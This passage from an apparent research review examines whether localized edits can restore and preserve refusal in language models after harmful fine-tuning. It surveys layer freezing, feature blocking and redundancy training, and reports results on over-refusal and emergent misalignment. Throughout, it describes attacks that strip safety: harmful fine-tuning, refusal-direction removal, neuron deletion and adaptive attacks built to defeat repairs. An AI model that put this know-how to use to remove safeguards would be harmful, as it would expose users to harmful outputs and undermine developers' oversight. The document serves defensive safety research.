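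Zavattari and colleagues also tried two rules for predicting which approach would suit a model. One used the overlap between the decision direction and a direction for answer style, and the other used the depth of the located layer. Both failed on new models. The failures are more credible because the researchers wrote down their criteria and predictions before seeing the results, although they didn't register them publicly. They didn't train equally wide bands elsewhere in the network, so Qwen's success might come from training fewer layers rather than from their location.

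Varying the width of the band in Gemma showed that an edit can be too small. With three layers, the adapter couldn't learn the corrections. With eight to 12, it learned never to ask anything. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when the band covered 18 of the 26 layers. Qwen needed only eight of its 36 layers, so the width needed varies by model.

### From facts and agents to refusal

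As with other behaviors, a component can probably take part in refusal without being the best place to change it. For example, copying activity into 17 attention heads made a damaged model safer, but fine-tuning had reportedly left those heads' weights unchanged, so resetting them would have done nothing.

The lesson about editing the source of a fact is harder to transfer. In unlearning, the source contains what the developer wants to remove. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but it often no longer refuses them. Searching for the layers where that information first appears could therefore lead to a part that needs no repair. The agents had a similar problem. In four of the five families, the hidden state marked the request as clear even when the model asked a question. Zavattari and colleagues strengthened that signal in two of those families,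 but this prevented at most one unnecessary question in each. For refusal, the better target may be the later stage that turns the information into a decision.

Unlearning also has to block every route to a fact, whereas restoration needs only one working route to a refusal. The exact location should therefore matter less for restoration, at least until someone tries to disable the new route.

The agent study is probably the closest parallel, because a safe model also has to follow a conditional rule, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If refusal behaves like the agents' questions, an edit that is too narrow could teach the model to refuse too much. SLDR lost accuracy when its adapter was always on, which is consistent with this, but NeST's much smaller edit caused little over-refusal, at least on an easy test. NeST's training also included harmless questions with helpful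 answers, so the training data may matter as much as the size of the edit.

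## Whether restored safety survives further fine-tuning

A repair is of limited use if it lasts only until the model's next round of training. Three kinds of experiment bear on this, and they answer different questions:

- Fine-tuning a restored model again tests directly whether the restored refusals last.
- Repeating harmful training with a located region frozen tests whether training can remove refusal without changing that region.
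- Disabling selected neurons or directions tests whether refusal depends on a few components that an attacker could delete.

No one seems to have published an experiment that repairs a damaged model with a localized edit and then fine-tunes it again. This is true for edits of every size covered so far, from low-rank subspaces to single weights. Behrouzi and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from the attacks that NeST is meant to withstand. The available evidence comes from models whose developers restored or added safety through broader training, and from attempts to protect a region identified as important for safety.

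### Damaging a repaired model again

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues damaged and then repaired Llama-3.1-8B's safety over five rounds. In each round, they trained it on 390 harmful questions to prefer harmful answers, then trained it on 950 safety examples to prefer safe ones. They used ORPO for both steps and merged each adapter into the model before the next step, so the changes accumulated.

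The repairs worked well at first, but further harmful training still raised the share of unsafe answers. The share after this training was lower in the later rounds than at the start. The repairs also became less effective, as the share of unsafe answers remaining after each repair tended to rise. General ability declined modestly over the five rounds.

The results were worse with the smaller set of 500 safety examples, which had removed few of the unsafe answers even in the first round. In later rounds, the share of unsafe answers settled at about 77%, and neither damage nor repair changed it much. Repair worked best when Zhang, Li and colleagues reused the 390 harmful questions and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, but even that didn't return the model to its earlier state.

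Later attacks had a weaker effect, but this doesn't show that the model had become resistant, because every attack used the same questions and method. New harmful data might have worked better. The experiment also covers only one model, and the repair wasn't localized.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more worrying result from comparing safety added late with the safety a model already had. The researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then used LoRA to make the model safer, with probes that detected harmful content in the hidden states of its answers. Training pushed those states toward the side the probes classified as harmless, and the researchers kept updating the probes to make them harder for the model to evade.

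Next, they fine-tuned the resulting models and the original Llama on 400 conversations. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 harmful prompts were, from 0 (harmless) to 1. The second row is for the probe-trained model that did best when the data included harmful conversations.

| Model | Before | Harmless data only | 20% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
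| Safety added with probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The two models looked equally safe before further training on harmless conversations, which left the original Llama almost unchanged but removed the new safety of all four probe-trained models. A safety test taken right after a repair may therefore be a poor predictor of how long the repair will last.

The researchers suggest that further training easily overrides the small LoRA update that made the models safe, but they didn't test this. If they are right, small repairs might be fragile in general. But the probe-trained models were also unusual in that they almost never refused, and instead reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones or produced disrupted text. Training on ordinary helpful conversations could directly remove such answers, which might explain why the model in the table became more harmful after training on harmless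 data than on data that was 20% harmful. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could use a LoRA update of the same size to train a model to give ordinary refusals, then repeat the test.

### Training around frozen layers

A localized repair would have the best chance of surviving further fine-tuning if the repaired region were frozen. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this. They first used lockstep patching, which copies clean hidden states into a damaged model, to find the transition depth at which refusal returns. They then took the undamaged models, froze every layer up to roughly that depth, and trained only the layers above it on 100 harmful examples.

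Freezing the lower layers would make this test easier for a repair to pass, since someone who downloads a real model can train any layer. Even with those layers frozen, training reduced refusal of harmful prompts from between 91% and 100% in the clean models to at most 3% in all six.

Freezing many layers also leaves fewer weights to train, which could weaken an attack by itself. To control for this, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network. Refusal again fell to 7% or less, but the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe differed between the two setups. The table shows these shares, with ranges covering three training runs.

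| Model | Layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, matched layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
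| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the located layers reduced unsafe answers in all six models, while the matched freeze had a clear effect only in Qwen. The position of the frozen layers therefore matters, even though this isn't visible in refusal rates. Across the six models, answers that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 7% to 30% of all answers. Two-thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning, and nearly all were fluent. The models seem to have kept some safe behavior that a search for refusal phrases doesn't detect. But most of the models still answered more than half of the harmful prompts unsafely, so the protection was far from adequate.

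The result doesn't depend on LoRA. With full fine-tuning of Llama and the same layers frozen, the refusal rate was again at most 1%. Unsafe answers fell from 96–98% to 67–85%, and the matched freeze made no difference.

### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues repeated the patching test on Llama models trained with different numbers of layers frozen. Freezing layers moved the transition depth instead of preserving refusal, so the damage did not have to be in one place.

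| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or above |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Some of this movement is unavoidable. Frozen layers are identical in the clean and damaged models, so copying a clean state into one of them changes nothing. Once layers 0 to 17 are frozen, the transition can't be lower than layer 18. But the method doesn't guarantee that the transition will move as far as it did. Refusal stayed low when Lee and colleagues copied clean states at layers 18, 21 and 24, and returned only when they copied them about ten layers above the boundary.

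In the reverse test, copying states from the damaged model into the clean one at layers 28, 30 and 31 lowered refusal from at least 93% to zero. States from a model trained on harmless data lowered it only to between 70% and 85%, so most of the effect came from the harmful training.

The unrestricted attack had also changed the upper layers, but not enough to stop the model from refusing when clean states were copied in at layer 15. Training changed the upper layers more when it was limited to them. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, while the average change in each matrix still open to training rose to 157%. These larger changes apparently compensated for the frozen layers.

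Only Llama shows a large move, and the evidence for relocation is much weaker in the other five models. The transition was two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. In OLMo-2-7B, it was at layer 18 in all three restricted runs, but it was already there in one unrestricted run. The failure to preserve refusal is still general across these models.

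### How much of the network training needs

Training only the last one or two layers was enough to cut refusals of harmful prompts to at most 13% in four of the six models (Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi). But the models' answers weren't always harmful. When only one layer was trained, 45% to 62% of Llama's answers were unsafe, compared with at most 3% of Qwen's.

The two OLMo models are exceptions. The table shows how often they still refused after training on 100 harmful examples.

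| Model | Last two layers trained | Last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 66–73% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 90–96% |

OLMo-2-13B gave no unsafe answers when fine-tuning could change only its last layer. Freezing the same number of final layers instead protected both models less, so the benefit wasn't simply due to training fewer weights. The reason OLMo differs is unknown. A defense that depends on freezing almost the whole network also severely limits legitimate fine-tuning.

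Protecting only a band in the middle also leaves the lowest layers open, and harmful training can undo safety through those layers alone. When Lee and colleagues left only the four lowest layers open to training, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Most of the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues call safety layers begin at layer 6, above these four, which may be one reason why freezing the bands protected refusal no better than freezing other layers.

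### When freezing helps

Freezing layers preserves refusal much better when there is little harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama refused at least 91% of harmful prompts with layers 0 to 17 frozen, compared with 16% to 24% with the matched freeze and at most 5% with nothing frozen. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all of its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some. The test was uninformative for Yi, where the matched freeze worked almost as well, and for OLMo-2-13B, where so few examples didn't remove refusal even with nothing frozen.

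The most practical result concerns mixed data, such as a customer's dataset that contains a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples and varied the harmful share:

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, matched layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

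The model also learned its harmless task with the layers frozen, though in most runs slightly less well than without the freeze. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, this was one of the clearest benefits of localization in the literature. The benefit came from choosing the right layers, since freezing the same number of other layers did almost nothing.

The 5% figure may not be a general limit. In a dataset of 100 examples, it means five harmful ones, the same number that Llama withstood when it trained on harmful data alone. A customer with 10,000 examples and the same share would have 500 harmful ones. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, the freeze would probably fail in that case. Lee and colleagues never used more than 100 harmful examples, so their results can't show which matters more.

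### Five checks for a localized defense

On Llama-3.1-8B, an adaptive attack by someone who knew about the repair defeated top-two removal, and refusal was zero after the repair. Lee and colleagues use this result and the freezing experiments to derive five checks that a defense should pass before anyone relies on the location it uses.

1. *Tell the attacker about the defense.* Layer freezing and top-two removal both worked in some settings, but refusal fell to zero under attacks designed around them.
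2. *Report the range in which it works.* Freezing protected Llama against five harmful examples and failed well before 100. Either result by itself would be misleading.
3. *Test harmless prompts.* A high refusal rate can hide severe over-refusal, as it did in the repair that made a model refuse 66% of harmless prompts.
4. *Compare it with a matched control.* Against ordinary attacks, a projection similar to Safe LoRA restored more refusal than shrinking the update equally. Against two adaptive attacks, shrinking worked just as well.
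5. *Give the defender a way to see failure coming.* Lee and colleagues built a detector that looks for warning signs in the fine-tuning update. It flagged only three of 14 cases in which top-two removal failed.

In the fourth check's control, projection and shrinking both restored refusal to between 92% and 98% after the two adaptive attacks, including the one that defeated top-two removal. But those attacks targeted top-two removal, and nobody tested one that targeted projection. Shrinking an update to about a tenth of its size would also remove most of what a model had learned from legitimate fine-tuning.

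The fifth check matters less when a developer can find the failure by running harmful prompts through the repaired model, which is how Lee and colleagues identified the 14 failures. An advance warning would be more valuable for damage that ordinary prompts don't reveal, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

None of the five checks involves fine-tuning the model again after a repair. Even the attack designed to defeat a repair happens before the repair, so a method could pass all five checks and still lose its effect when the model is next fine-tuned.

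### Blocking features instead of layers

Another way to protect a located mechanism is to control what it does during training while letting its weights change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this in *BLOCK-EM* for emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior spreads beyond the domain of the training data.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. They looked for features that changed when Llama-3.1-8B became misaligned. From these, they kept a few that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. During new fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction from its value in the original model. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

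$$L_{\text{block}}=\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k^{\text{new}}-z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

If a feature has the value 0.5 in the original model and 0.8 in the new one, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If the feature's value falls to 0.3, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead of increases.

The method reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow training task fell by about 4%. The test was demanding because the task was to give bad answers in one area, such as incorrect financial advice, while behaving well everywhere else.

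With longer training, however, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with the model producing the same behavior through other features or layers. Their changes to the method restored only part of the protection, and they suggest extending it to more features and several layers.

BLOCK-EM's results resemble those of layer freezing, which also worked for a small amount of harmful training and failed for more. Both methods targeted something that affected the behavior, but enough training still changed the behavior by other means. BLOCK-EM concerns emergent misalignment and acts during fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about restored refusal. But it suggests that the problem isn't limited to large units such as layers, since the features it targeted were very specific.

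### Training refusal without its main neurons

If damage can move to other parts of the network, refusal might last longer when more than one part can produce it. Two methods try to build in this redundancy by training a model to refuse while its main refusal components are switched off.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, address attackers who find a model's safety neurons and delete them. Their training works as follows:

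1. They locate neurons with the same kind of linear probe and threshold that NeST uses.
2. They give the model a harmful prompt, set those neurons' activity to zero, and train it to refuse anyway. All weights can change.
3. They give it a harmless prompt with every neuron active, and train it to match the original model's answer.

The two losses are added, with weights of 5 and 0.5:

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{refusal, neurons off}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{match original, neurons on}}$$

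A refusal that depends only on the missing neurons can't lower the first loss, so the model has to learn to refuse using other neurons. Training used 600 pairs of prompts.

Ying and colleagues tested the result by searching each trained model again and deleting the neurons that the new search found. This is a fairer test than deleting the original set, because training might only have moved refusal into another small group of neurons. Across ten models, the number of harmful answers to 313 prompts after deletion fell from between 80 and 279 to between 1 and 44.

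The table compares this with two other approaches. SN-Tune strengthens the located neurons, while the other method freezes them during safety training so that training builds refusal into other neurons. The figures for both come from earlier work.

| Model | Original model | SN-Tune | Located neurons frozen | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 273 | 183 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 214 | 54 | 1 |
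| Gemma-7B | 210 | 211 | 23 | 30 |

SN-Tune gave little protection, which suggests a weakness in repairs that strengthen a few located neurons. If the repair makes refusal depend more on those neurons, an attacker who finds them can remove refusal.

Ying and colleagues also included a matched control, which is rare in studies of these methods. They repeated the training with no neurons switched off, and again with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons switched off.

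| Model | Original model | None switched off | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 220 | 209 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 120 | 103 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 225 | 217 | 4 |

Switching off random neurons did hardly any better than switching off none, while switching off the selected neurons made a very large difference. Localization clearly helps here, but it has an advantage it wouldn't have against fine-tuning, because the attack and the defense both select neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Ying and colleagues partly addressed this with a second attack that selects neurons in another way and deletes them in five rounds. On AdvBench, this attack made the original models answer about 96% of harmful prompts on average, but it succeeded on at most 6% in four newly trained models.

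The protection lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 33% to 26% in Gemma and from 90% to 88% in Phi-4, although accuracy rose slightly in Llama-3-8B. Over-refusal remains largely untested, because Ying and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only in answers to 100 math problems. They found none with the full method, but up to 73 when they left out the loss for harmless prompts.

### Building several refusal directions

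Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to directions in the hidden state. In four models, they found that removing a single refusal direction made attacks succeed far more often, even though other directions also contribute to refusal. They call such models fail-open because the failure of one part leads to compliance, whereas a fail-closed model would still refuse.

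Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it from every hidden state, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for a new direction and repeats the process with all the earlier ones removed as well. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far, each hidden state $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

For example, if the first direction is (1, 0), the state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), so the model has to base its refusal on the second number. In the same training, the model also learns to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

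Across five models and six ways of disguising harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 1.6%. The models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. Coalson and Hong measured this rate with prompts from XSTest and Alpaca, which also supplied training data, so the models may refuse more harmless prompts from other sources. Training about 5% of the parameters with LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning, so a model can learn redundant refusals without changes to all its weights.

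### Why redundancy may not stop fine-tuning

Neither result shows that redundant refusals survive further training, and surviving deletion doesn't imply that they would. The main tests of fail-closed alignment use disguised prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, and Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude retraining from the attacks they consider.

Suppose a model refuses when its neurons' signals total at least 10, and redundancy training has given it eight neurons that each send 2.5. The total is 20. If an attacker deletes any three of these neurons, the total falls to 12.5 and the model still refuses. But fine-tuning can weaken all eight at once. If it lowers each signal to 1.2, the total is 9.6 and the model complies. Training on harmful answers favors any change that makes compliance more likely, whichever neurons produce the refusal.

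Redundancy could still make refusal last longer, because fine-tuning would have to weaken the refusal signals more before the model stopped refusing. It might help most against harmless fine-tuning, which doesn't directly train the model against refusing. Researchers could test this by repairing copies of one damaged model with a localized edit, an equally large edit in a random place, a broad edit and a method that builds in redundancy. They could then fine-tune every copy, along with the original aligned model, on the same harmless data and on increasing numbers of harmful examples. Comparing how much training each model withstands would show whether finer localization makes a repair more or less durable.
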